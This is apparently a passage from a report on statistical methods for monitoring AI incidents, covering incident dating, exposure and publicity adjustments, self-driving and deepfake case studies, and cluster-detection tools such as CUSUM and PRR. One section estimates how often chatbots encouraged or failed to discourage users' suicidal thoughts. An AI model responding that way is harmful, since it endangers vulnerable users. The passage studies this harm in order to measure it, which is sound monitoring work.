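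### Uncertain dates, repeated harms and missing causes

Some incidents have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to thousands of families being falsely accused of fraud. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody can say precisely when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some of the families' children went into foster care. Even for simpler events, finding the first date of harm and the developer is time-consuming, according to Kate Perkins, an editor interviewed by the AI Incident Database.

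Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference for dating an incident: the date of the event, the first harm in a longer episode, the earliest event in a series, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, and, as a last resort, the publication date of the main source. Substitutes for the event date are reasonable for a single record but can create false clusters. If a newspaper uncovers five old failures with no known dates, all five may be recorded under the date of the article. A monitor should therefore store the kind of date alongside each date, and exclude substitutes when looking for events close together in time.

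Repeated harms are hard to tell apart when reports lack technical detail. Paeth and colleagues give the example of a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports and investigations often group such accidents without the details that would distinguish them, so an editor cannot tell whether one fault recurred or several faults had similar results.

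An incident record may lack a cause because the developer has not published it or because nobody can recover it. The logs may have missed the relevant inputs or been destroyed, or the developer may not know how a customer modified the system. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy handles this uncertainty by having annotators label each cause "known" or "potential" and store the supporting text and their reasoning, so that a later editor can upgrade or withdraw the label when new evidence arrives.

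### Five records with one supplier

In this invented example, five products use an outside supplier's software to read scanned documents, then pass the text to a language model.

| Sector | Reported failure | Model | Scanning supplier | Event | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Wrong dose suggested; pharmacist noticed | A | K (known) | 3 March | 6 March |
| Freight | Shipment held at customs | B | K (known) | 4 March | 29 April |
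| Insurance | Claim overpaid | A | K (known) | 5 March | 17 March |
| University | Applicant wrongly rejected | C | K (estimated) | 9 March | 2 June |
| Local council | Building permit refused | B | K (known) | 10 March | 12 May |

Sorting these five incidents by sector puts each in its own group. Sorting by model gives two pairs and one single incident, and no more than two were reported in any month. But all five records list supplier K, and the events all happened within eight days.

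The monitor now has a reason to compare how the failures happened. The pharmacy, the insurer and the council had each recorded that a decimal point disappeared from a scan, turning a dose of 2.5 mg into 25 mg, for example. The freight company and the university had entered "unknown". When the monitor asks them to look again, the freight company finds that 1.8 tonnes became 18, and the university finds that a grade average of 3.7 became 37. The university also confirms who its supplier is, which its staff had inferred from an old contract.

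If the records had contained only the OECD's mandatory fields, the monitor would have depended on someone noticing a lost decimal point in descriptions that might not mention one. A shared supplier is still only a lead, because if K served nine in ten such products, there would be a 59% chance that five unrelated records all listed it.

### Objections to detailed records

A list of suppliers may reveal trade secrets, and detailed records add to companies' fear of lawsuits. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives that fear as one reason companies and governments have not built the network of connected databases that McGregor hoped for when starting the AI Incident Database eight years ago.

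Confidential fields would let a monitor search supplier names without publishing them. Each version of a component could also have a coded identifier, which suppliers would pass on to their customers. Two reports with the same code would match even if neither named the supplier. Cybersecurity already has common identifiers for publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. Everyone would have to use the same component codes, and a trusted party would have to keep the key so that it could contact the supplier. Competitors might still guess the name behind a code that only a few products use. Neither measure removes the legal risk, since a court may be able to demand the records.

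Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting full conversation logs than to the linking fields. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from data without names. But a monitor can match two scheduling failures by model and date without knowing anything about the patients. The logs can stay with the company until an investigator needs them. An exact date at a small hospital might still identify someone, so the public version of the record could give only the month.

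The burden on the reporter is harder to avoid. A hospital administrator may not know which model the scheduler uses, and a long form might discourage them from reporting at all. Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking first for what the reporter can reasonably provide, then using a common number to link follow-up and final reports to the first. That requires a way to contact the reporter again, which favours confidential reports over anonymous ones. Providers usually know more about a product's parts than their customers do, so it makes sense to ask providers for the component codes and accept "unknown" from the hospital.

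Often nobody knows the cause when the first report is due. That is a good reason to ask about parts, which a provider can list before anyone knows which one failed. The provider can add the cause later in an amendment, as long as the register keeps the earlier version and the date of each change. Without that history, someone reviewing a missed warning could not tell what the monitor knew at the time.

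## Telling a rising failure rate from more use and more reporting

Even with good records, a monitor has to distinguish a rising failure rate from growth in use or reporting, which can also raise the number of recorded failures.

### Three factors behind a count

A count of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

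In an invented example, hospitals use AI schedulers to make a million bookings a month. One booking in 10,000 goes wrong and harms a patient, and staff report a tenth of these failures. Doubling the number of bookings, the failure rate or the share of failures reported would double the number of reports.

| Change | Bookings | Harms per 10,000 bookings | Share reported | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
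| None | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Use doubles | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Failure rate doubles | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Reporting doubles | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

Opposite changes can cancel out. Should the failure rate double while staff report half as often, the register would still receive 10 reports.

If reports double while bookings rise by 60%, reports per booking rise by 25% (2 divided by 1.6). That increase comes from a higher failure rate, more reporting, or both. Booking figures cannot separate the two, but an audit could. If the logs of a sample of hospitals contain 50 failures and the register has five of them, staff report about 10% of failures. A later audit would show whether that share has changed.

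### Correcting for delay, use and publicity

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the counts in the AI Incident Database for late reports, then for use, and finally for publicity, using corrections adapted from disease surveillance.

Recent months seem to have had fewer incidents than they did because some have not been reported yet. To correct for this, the study measures the lag between event and report in older records, leaving out impossible lags and those over five years, to find the share of incidents usually reported within one month, two months and so on. It then divides each recent count by the share that should have been reported by now to estimate the full number, a technique known as nowcasting. For example, if 20% of incidents are normally reported in the month they happen, three reports so far this month give an estimate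 of 15 incidents.

Reporting lags vary widely by type of incident. The average was 170 days for self-driving cars, whereas half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported within a day. The study therefore corrects the last six months of the car data and the last four months of the deepfake data.

The correction also magnifies errors. When it multiplies a count by five, the most the study allows for deepfakes, one stray report adds five incidents to the estimate. It can also mislead when reporting delays change. If a new law doubled the share of incidents reported in the first month to 40%, the same 15 incidents would produce six early reports, which the old correction would turn into an estimate of 30.

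To adjust for use, an analyst divides incidents by exposure, such as miles driven. If nobody publishes the exposure, the analyst needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that should rise and fall with it. A good proxy closely tracks the number of opportunities for harm. For hospital scheduling systems, the number of bookings would be a better proxy than the number of client hospitals, because an existing client can move more departments onto the system, which increases use but not the number of clients.

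Abraham and colleagues measure publicity with Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a term. They fit a statistical model that predicts the number of deepfake incidents each month from exposure, searches for "deepfake" and a time trend, then compare the actual number with the prediction. Other things being equal, the model predicts 1.88 times as many incidents in a month when search interest is one standard deviation (about 24 points on a 100-point scale) above average as in a month of average interest. Fifteen incidents in the first month would therefore correspond to about eight in the second. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with publicity having no effect (p = 0.121).

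This adjustment can remove real harm from the signal. A surge in deepfake fraud makes people search for "deepfake", so correcting for searches may hide part of the surge. The time trend can cause a similar problem because it can curve upwards. If deepfakes became steadily more harmful, the trend would absorb much of the change, leaving little of it in the difference between actual and predicted incidents.

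An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), uses a simpler method, dividing the number of AI incidents in the news by the number of all AI-related events that the OECD's software detects there. Incidents have increased but this ratio has stayed stable, which suggests that incidents are growing in step with AI news. The ratio does not show whether AI systems fail more often per use, because the volume of AI news depends on many things besides use.

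### Self-driving cars: checking the news against mandatory records

California offers a rare chance to check these methods because companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report collisions within ten days and disclose the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports.

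From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no delay of up to six months made it statistically significant.

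The study then sorted each month into one of six phases, by the level of incidents and whether they were rising. The phases are no recorded occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated (persistently common, without effective controls), endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each is meant to suggest a policy response, from watching for early signs to audits and enforcement. If the news data were a good substitute for mandatory records, both series would usually be in the same phase.

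They agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses such a result as a single number. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest value that this difference could take. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it was 0.062:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

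The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. By its figures, the phases matched in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. They could not match in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents in those months while California had collisions in every month. But even in the other 39, the phases differed twice as often as they matched. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the database includes incidents outside California.

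News-based data failed most clearly in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the level of incidents in the news-based data rose over the following six months because the suspension attracted so much coverage, so a monitor who relied on the news would have thought the danger was increasing.

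Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat while the rate per mile declined. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the calculation divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

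### What experts can add

Because the automatic method failed this test, Abraham and colleagues recommend that people who know the technology decide which phase it is in, using incident data and statistics as evidence. To demonstrate, they read the database's reports on self-driving cars themselves, without consulting California's records. They excluded Tesla incidents because a human was supervising those cars, and looked for signs of new deployments. Three events stood out: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's growth in California, marked by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023.

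According to the paper, this reading identified two of the most important breaks in the data. The match is loose, since the nearest breaks in California's records came in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the dates the reading identified. The authors read the reports themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already knew how the industry had developed. They also assumed that companies do not make their cars less safe, so the exercise could find changes in the amount of driving but not a decline in safety.

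The case for experts therefore supports caution about automatic methods more than it shows that panels work. A better test would give several experts the same reports up to a certain date, ask each to choose a phase independently, and compare their answers with mandatory records they had not seen. In the conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues describe their framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

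### Deepfakes: an adjusted signal without a check

No authority keeps mandatory records of deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. To estimate exposure, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like or want to find again. They added up the stars of eight projects for faking faces or voices, halving each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

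The database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Monthly counts stayed close to zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the corrections for delay, tools and publicity, the signal shifted upwards in March 2022, well before the raw counts surged. It averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the remaining 43 months. The authors conclude that deepfake harm had become endemic.

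The study found the break by looking back from 2025, with a model fitted to the whole period. In March 2022 nobody had the later data, and the database was receiving less than one deepfake incident a month. The study therefore doesn't show that monitors could have used adjusted data to detect the change that early.

The date is also less certain than it looks. When the authors repeated the analysis with other settings for how quickly stars lose weight, the main break moved to February 2022. A rerun with the original 24-month setting put it in September 2021. The main result divides the data into three periods. With five periods, the signal stays close to its long-run average until the end of 2022 and is clearly above it only from January 2023, when raw counts also surged, so the early warning largely disappears.

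The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Roop as created on 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break. Roop may have contributed to the 2023 surge but cannot explain a change in early 2022. All the versions show a quiet period followed by a busier one, and that broad result is much safer to rely on than the month or the cause.

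The same caution applies to the study's claim that a TikTok policy change in August 2020 sharply reduced the risk. The claim is based on comparing the three months before the change with the three after, but the database averaged 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so three months would usually contain one incident or none.

### How far to trust GitHub stars

A GitHub star shows that someone noticed a tool, but that person may never have used it, while another may have used it to make thousands of fake videos. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) cites earlier research finding that stars do not correlate highly with downloads and installations. It also describes a black market in which companies buy stars to impress investors and criminals buy them to promote malware.

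Errors in a proxy matter most when they change over time. If stars always overstated use by a factor of ten, the error would cancel out in a comparison of two years. But if use and incidents both double while the number of stars quadruples, incidents per star halve and the tools appear to have become safer, even though the true rate has not changed.

From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the whole period, yet in the five-period version the adjusted signal fell almost to its long-run average because stars had increased so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or stars had merely grown faster than incidents. Stars roughly indicate whether tools are becoming easier to obtain, but they cannot show whether deepfakes have become more or less harmful per use. A second proxy with different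 weaknesses, such as downloads or visits to commercial face-swapping sites, would help. If the two proxies showed different directions of change, the monitor should not report a direction.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and ask whether harm grew faster than exposure, rather than tracking phases month by month. Their study shares three authors with that of Abraham and colleagues. Their method depends less on complete reporting. If the public learns of 10% of harms in both years, the total is far too low, but the growth from one year to the next is right. The method still fails if the share reported changes.

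An analyst begins by writing a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the schedulers, it might be "Among hospital patients whose appointments an AI system books, how many miss treatment because of a booking error per calendar year?" The analyst must then decide, for example, whether to count a double booking that a nurse corrected in time.

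The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best evidence available, which the framework ranks in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. Tier 2 combines several proxies. At tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and gives no estimate. The weakest evidence determines the confidence in the answer, so excellent crash data cannot make up for poor mileage data.

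Comparing the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure gives one of four labels.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm needs an urgent search for causes and perhaps regulation. A mitigating harm suggests that safeguards are working but need watching. When a harm is concentrating, fewer people face the risk but those who do fare worse, so protection should target them. A receding harm may need no new action. A harm is "unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain or too close to flat.

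Self-driving cars are the best example of the method. US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They give a 91% weight to "mitigating".

The 2025 mileage is the weak point. The study scaled up Waymo's own figures using the average of two estimates of the company's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would give about 234 million miles, with about 4.4 crashes per million, or about 137 million miles, with about 7.5. Both rates are below 9.4, so the direction of change is the same with either estimate.

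Deliberate harm is much harder to classify, because attackers do not publish how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues found that complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but they could not tell how many attempts used deepfakes, so they left deepfake investment scams unclassifiable. Abraham and colleagues had used GitHub stars to label deepfakes in general endemic. The two studies address different questions, but neither has a count of deepfake use, so declining to classify is more defensible.

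### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count it as harm when a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. News reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, as the count of database entries showed earlier, so the researchers built tier 2 estimates from company figures.

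It scaled ChatGPT's weekly user count to cover US users of all chatbots, giving about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate how many were harmful, the study used OpenAI's tests of its models. It assumed that chatbots gave undesirable answers in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

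| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The change in the rate is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure, or about 1.7 / 3. The paper prints this division upside down but states the result correctly. Each conversation had become less likely to go wrong, but the number that went wrong rose by about two-thirds. Exposure went up and the rate went down, so the label is "mitigating".

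Each estimate could be wrong, so Mengesha and colleagues also calculated how certain the label is. They assumed a 95% chance that each true harm figure is between half and twice its estimate, and the same chance that each true exposure figure is within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. They then drew thousands of random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

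To get these weights, the method starts with the shares of random draws in which the rate falls or rises, which are about 82% and 14% with the study's inputs. It then moves part of both groups to "unclassifiable" to reflect doubt about the direction. Reading 58.6% as the chance that the rate fell therefore makes the evidence look weaker than the calculation implies. The method also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the study calculated harm from exposure. If the study overestimated the number of conversations, it also overestimated the number of harmful ones, and much of that error cancels out in the rate.

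A larger doubt is that the apparent improvement comes entirely from the 60%, 20% and 8% figures, which OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations with its own models. Ordinary conversations probably went wrong less often. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much, particularly those that play characters, which are popular with teenagers. The label would be more convincing if several companies published results from the same independent test.

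Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. On the study's assumptions, about 51,000 relevant conversations a week took place in January 2024, and 60% of them, or roughly 31,000, were harmful. In December 2025 there were about 365,000 a week, of which 8%, or roughly 29,000, were harmful. The weekly number of harmful conversations had returned to about its January 2024 level, even though the total for the year had risen. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period. A monitor should also look at monthly or quarterly figures where the data allow.

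### When a falling rate is not enough

A falling rate may reassure a manufacturer whose product is improving, but a hospital or a court cannot work out from the rate alone how many cases to expect. If use triples, the rate has to fall to a third of its former level to keep the number of cases constant. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a harm labelled "mitigating" can still be large and growing, and that the label should always appear beside the underlying figures.

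The growing total matters even more if the damage accumulates. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a civilisation could collapse without any single AI system causing a catastrophe. In this account, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken the institutions that would normally repair the damage. Each new disruption then does more damage than the last, until a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed sets off a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

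Kasirzadeh does not discuss falling rates, but the argument applies to them because the amount of harm an institution has to deal with wears it down. Suppose a crisis service can help 1,000 people a week, and 900 come to it each week because of harmful chatbot conversations. Use of chatbots then triples while the rate of harm falls to 40% of its former level. The service now receives 1,080 people a week, so its waiting list grows by 80 a week, or more than 4,000 in a year, even though "mitigating" would be the correct label for the chatbots throughout that year.

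One objection is that harms do not always add up in this way. The service could hire more staff, and people recover. AI may also prevent other harm, as when a self-driving car replaces a worse human driver, so the net harm is what matters. Another objection is that the combined effects of many small disruptions may be impossible to track. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. But Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and the paper's scenario of collapse in 2040 is a thought experiment, so a monitor cannot use it to calculate how close a society is to collapse.

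A monitor can still use the more modest point that institutions have limited capacity. Alongside the failure rate, it should track the total number of harms and whether those who deal with them are keeping up, using measures such as waiting times, unanswered complaints and the number of people turned away. It should also break the figures down by group, because the average can improve while one group, such as teenagers, fares worse. Kasirzadeh recommends separate monitoring bodies for different sectors that share data on emerging patterns. This would help when several harms reach one institution. For example, a hospital might face scheduling errors, deepfake fraud and more patients in crisis in the same month, even though three separate monitors each correctly report a falling rate.

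## Testing whether a cluster is more than chance

After allowing for growth in use and reporting, a monitor may still find more incidents than usual. The next step is to work out how often chance alone would produce that many.

### A baseline and a year of looks

Take an illustrative baseline of 1.5 major outages a week among a country's large online services. If the outages are independent and their average rate stays the same, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k outages is

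P(k) = e^(−1.5) × 1.5^k / k!

The probabilities for zero to four outages add up to 98.1%, so five or more should occur in about 1.9% of weeks. If a monitor had picked one week in advance and five outages occurred that week, that would be a fair reason to look for a cause.

But monitors usually check every week. The chance that all 52 weeks of a year stay below five is 0.9814 to the power of 52, or about 38%, so the chance of at least one week with five or more is about 62%. False patterns are even more likely if monitors count any seven consecutive days, because that includes bunches that cross from one calendar week into the next. The chance of finding five or more at some point in the year then rises to about 92%.

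Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but means a real change takes longer to detect. The last column below gives the average wait if the true rate doubles to three a week.

| Outages in a calendar week | Chance in one week | Chance of at least one such week in a year | Average wait after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.9% | 62% | 5 weeks |
| 6 or more | 0.4% | 21% | 12 weeks |
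| 7 or more | 0.1% | 5% | 30 weeks |

Which row to use depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a miss. The figures hold only if outages are independent and occur at a steady rate. If failures are more common at busy times of year, large weekly counts will occur more often than the table shows, even without any new fault.

### Clusters noticed after they happen

People usually notice a run of failures and then ask how unlikely it was, rather than choosing a week to examine in advance. "Humans see patterns in everything, regardless of whether they're there," the security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker during the outages of November 2026.

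One attempt to calculate the odds of those outages shows the difficulty. *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages* (Sellers, 2026) counted significant disruptions at "nationally important" institutions and found nine from 12 to 17 November. None of the earlier six-day periods it listed, going back to mid-August, had more than two. Those earlier periods had seven outages in 87 days, or about half an outage every six days. At that rate, the chance of nine in six days is far below one in a million.

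However, Sellers chose both the period and the definition after the outages. The six days run from the first failure to the last. The article first lists eight failures and later adds Amazon Web Services. The list also includes a 90-minute delay to United Airlines departures and a sign-in problem at the hotel chain Marriott. Reporters were looking for outages that week, and similar problems in September would have been much harder to find.

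A definition that existed beforehand gives a very different answer. The outage tracker Downdetector calls an outage large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Downdetector normally sees a little more than one large outage a week, and the November week had four. The typical five in 30 days mentioned earlier is 1.2 a week. At that rate, chance alone would produce four or more in 3.4% of weeks, or nearly two weeks a year.

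Only two other weeks in the past year had more than four large outages, and one of them was Christmas week. The Poisson model predicts fewer than one such week every two years, so large outages probably cluster somewhat more than it assumes, which makes the November count even less surprising. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that it looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

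A cluster noticed afterwards can still justify a test, provided the test uses new data. On 18 November, for example, a monitor could have decided to count Downdetector's large outages over the following eight weeks. The usual rate would produce about ten. Sixteen or more would occur about 4% of the time at that rate, and about 80% of the time if the rate had doubled.

### The cumulative sum chart

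A weekly threshold ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses, so it can detect a modest rise that lasts. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in the 1950s for inspecting factory output, and health agencies now use it to watch for outbreaks. The rule is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is this week's count, k is an allowance slightly above the baseline, and S(t) is the running total. Quiet weeks reduce the total, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, h.

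With a baseline of 1.5 outages a week, k = 2 and h = 5 are suitable settings for detecting a doubling. Suppose five successive weeks have 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4 outages. The running total is then 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the alarm comes in the fifth week. No single week has five outages, but the five weeks together have 16, compared with the 7.5 expected from the baseline.

If nothing has changed, these settings give a false alarm about every 97 weeks on average. They take about five weeks to detect a doubling. The simpler rule of reacting to any week with five outages is just as fast, but gives a false alarm about every 54 weeks.

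The chart needs an accurate baseline, which is hard to get from sparse data. If the chart assumes 1.5 outages a week but the true baseline is 2, it will give a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Twelve weeks of records with 18 outages are not enough to rule out this error, because they are compatible with any rate from 0.9 to 2.4 a week. Many kinds of AI harm produce only a few recorded incidents a year, and new versions of a model may make the old baseline irrelevant before there is enough data to estimate it. A CUSUM therefore suits frequent events, such as a hospital's corrected double bookings, better than rare injuries. It also needs the adjustment for exposure, because growth in use would steadily push the total up.

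### The space-time scan statistic

Sometimes the overall count is normal but many of the incidents are in one place. A space-time scan statistic, which the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff developed for disease data, looks for the most unusual concentration anywhere on a map and at any time. Software draws a circle, picks a period and counts the cases inside. It then repeats this for thousands of circles and periods, and gives each combination a score:

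LR = (c / E)^c × ((C − c) / (C − E))^(C − c)

C is the total number of cases, c is the number inside the circle during the period, and E is the number expected there in that period. The software scores only combinations of circle and period with more cases than expected and keeps the highest score.

The test then shuffles the dates among the cases, usually 999 times, and repeats the whole search on each shuffled set to account for having searched so many combinations. If 120 of the shuffled sets produce a top score at least as high as the real data's, the p-value is 121/1,000, or about 12%.

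AI incidents often have no useful location, but a monitor can search by sector, model or supplier instead. Suppose a register holds 100 incidents, and eight of them involve one supplier within three weeks, when two would be expected. The formula gives a score of about 196. If the monitor had chosen that supplier and those weeks in advance, the chance of eight or more incidents would be only 0.1%. But if the monitor searched 20 suppliers and every three-week period in a year, a score that high may be quite ordinary. The shuffled sets would show how often one occurs by chance.

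New York City's health department runs such a search every day for 35 diseases. Greene, Peterson and colleagues (2016), in *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection*, reported that it led to early detection of outbreaks of legionnaires' disease and shigellosis. The city has a laboratory report, a date and a home address for most cases.

AI registers seldom have records that complete. In the earlier example, the five failures with one scanning supplier would show up as a cluster only if the records named the supplier and dated the failures. When most groups have one incident or none, a single duplicate record can also produce the highest score in the register. Shuffling doesn't solve that, because it treats duplicates as independent events.

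### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug-safety agencies receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They can still ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is

PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

The product of interest has *n* reports, and *a* of them concern the harm in question. All other products together have *m* reports, and *c* of them concern that harm.

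Suppose 12 of 40 reports about one AI model describe false statements about bank accounts, compared with 30 of 400 reports about all other models. The shares are 30% and 7.5%, a ratio of 4. A common rule, from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) in *Use of proportional reporting ratios*, requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what equal shares would produce. Here it is about 19, so the cluster easily meets all three criteria and deserves investigation.

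The same paper gives a much more extreme case from British drug reports. About three-quarters of the reports on the antibiotic rifabutin concerned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, compared with roughly 0.1% of the reports on other drugs.

The ratio is very uncertain when there are few reports. With 12 of 40 reports, the ratio is 4 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.2. With 3 of 10, the ratio is still 4, but the interval runs from about 1.5 to 11. Missing model names add to the uncertainty, because a report that doesn't name the model can't be properly included in the calculation.

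The ratio also compares shares of complaints, which can change when the danger does not. If customers send 40 new complaints about the model's price, the share of account errors falls from 30% to 15% and the ratio falls to 2. A news story about account errors could raise both.

A more basic problem is that the PRR can flag a model that differs from the rest, but not a systemic fault that affects them all equally. If a faulty data supplier raised the share of account errors to 30% for every model, each model's ratio would be 1 and none would stand out. To detect a shared fault, a monitor needs a comparison over time.

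### Signs of an approaching tipping point

All three tools detect a change that has already begun to produce incidents. Some researchers hope to detect a collapse before it starts. Their approach applies to systems that normally recover from small disturbances, such as a lake that clears after a storm or a computer network that works through a backlog. Such a system may have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts to a different state and does not easily return. The theory of critical slowing down predicts that the system recovers more slowly from each disturbance as it nears the threshold. New disturbances then add to the lingering effects of earlier ones, so the system also varies more.

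A simple model shows how the two signs are related. Let x(t) be the distance from normal at time t:

x(t) = a × x(t−1) + a random shock

The number a is the fraction of a disturbance left after one period. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − a²). If a is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one period and the variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. If a rises to 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven periods to halve and the variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks. Analysts therefore look for variance and autocorrelation rising together. Autocorrelation is how closely each measurement resembles the previous one.

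Experiments have found these signs. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast populations under increasingly harsh conditions and found larger and longer fluctuations near collapse. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, spent three years adding predatory fish to a lake to destabilise its food web, and used a neighbouring lake as a comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. Both teams gradually applied pressure that they expected to cause a shift, and measured the system often.

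Outside experiments, the evidence is weaker, partly because researchers tend to study systems known to have collapsed. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point. A few collapsed anyway by chance, and when they selected only those runs, the data often seemed to contain a warning. Testing the method on historical collapses can therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Variance also rises if the shocks get larger. Incident counts can cause further false alarms when use grows, because the variance of a Poisson process equals its mean, so twice the use produces twice the variance.

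Some collapses give no such sign. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, found no slowing down in Greenland ice-core data before abrupt warmings in the last ice age, and concluded that random shocks had probably pushed the climate over the threshold. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found no slowing down before major stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable.

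Software can fail just as abruptly. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a faulty update ran worldwide without problems for more than three months. Then more than 80% of the affected type of server stopped responding within two hours.

A monitor should therefore not take steady performance as evidence of safety. Incident registers are a poor source for these indicators, which need long series of regular measurements. Operators could calculate them from their own data, such as how long a service takes to recover from each small overload, and treat a rise as a reason to investigate.

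### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

The November outages came from several organisations, and the public explanations changed as each one investigated.

Some of Microsoft's servers were already out of service on 11 November. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft first pointed to a recent server upgrade, but by 15 November it had traced the fault to the July update, which could make servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they focused on weaker hardware, where the problem was less severe.

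The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams service had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Each time a server froze, its traffic moved to others, which froze too. The failure spread inside Microsoft's service, but other companies' Windows servers were not at risk because standard copies of Windows did not contain the defect.

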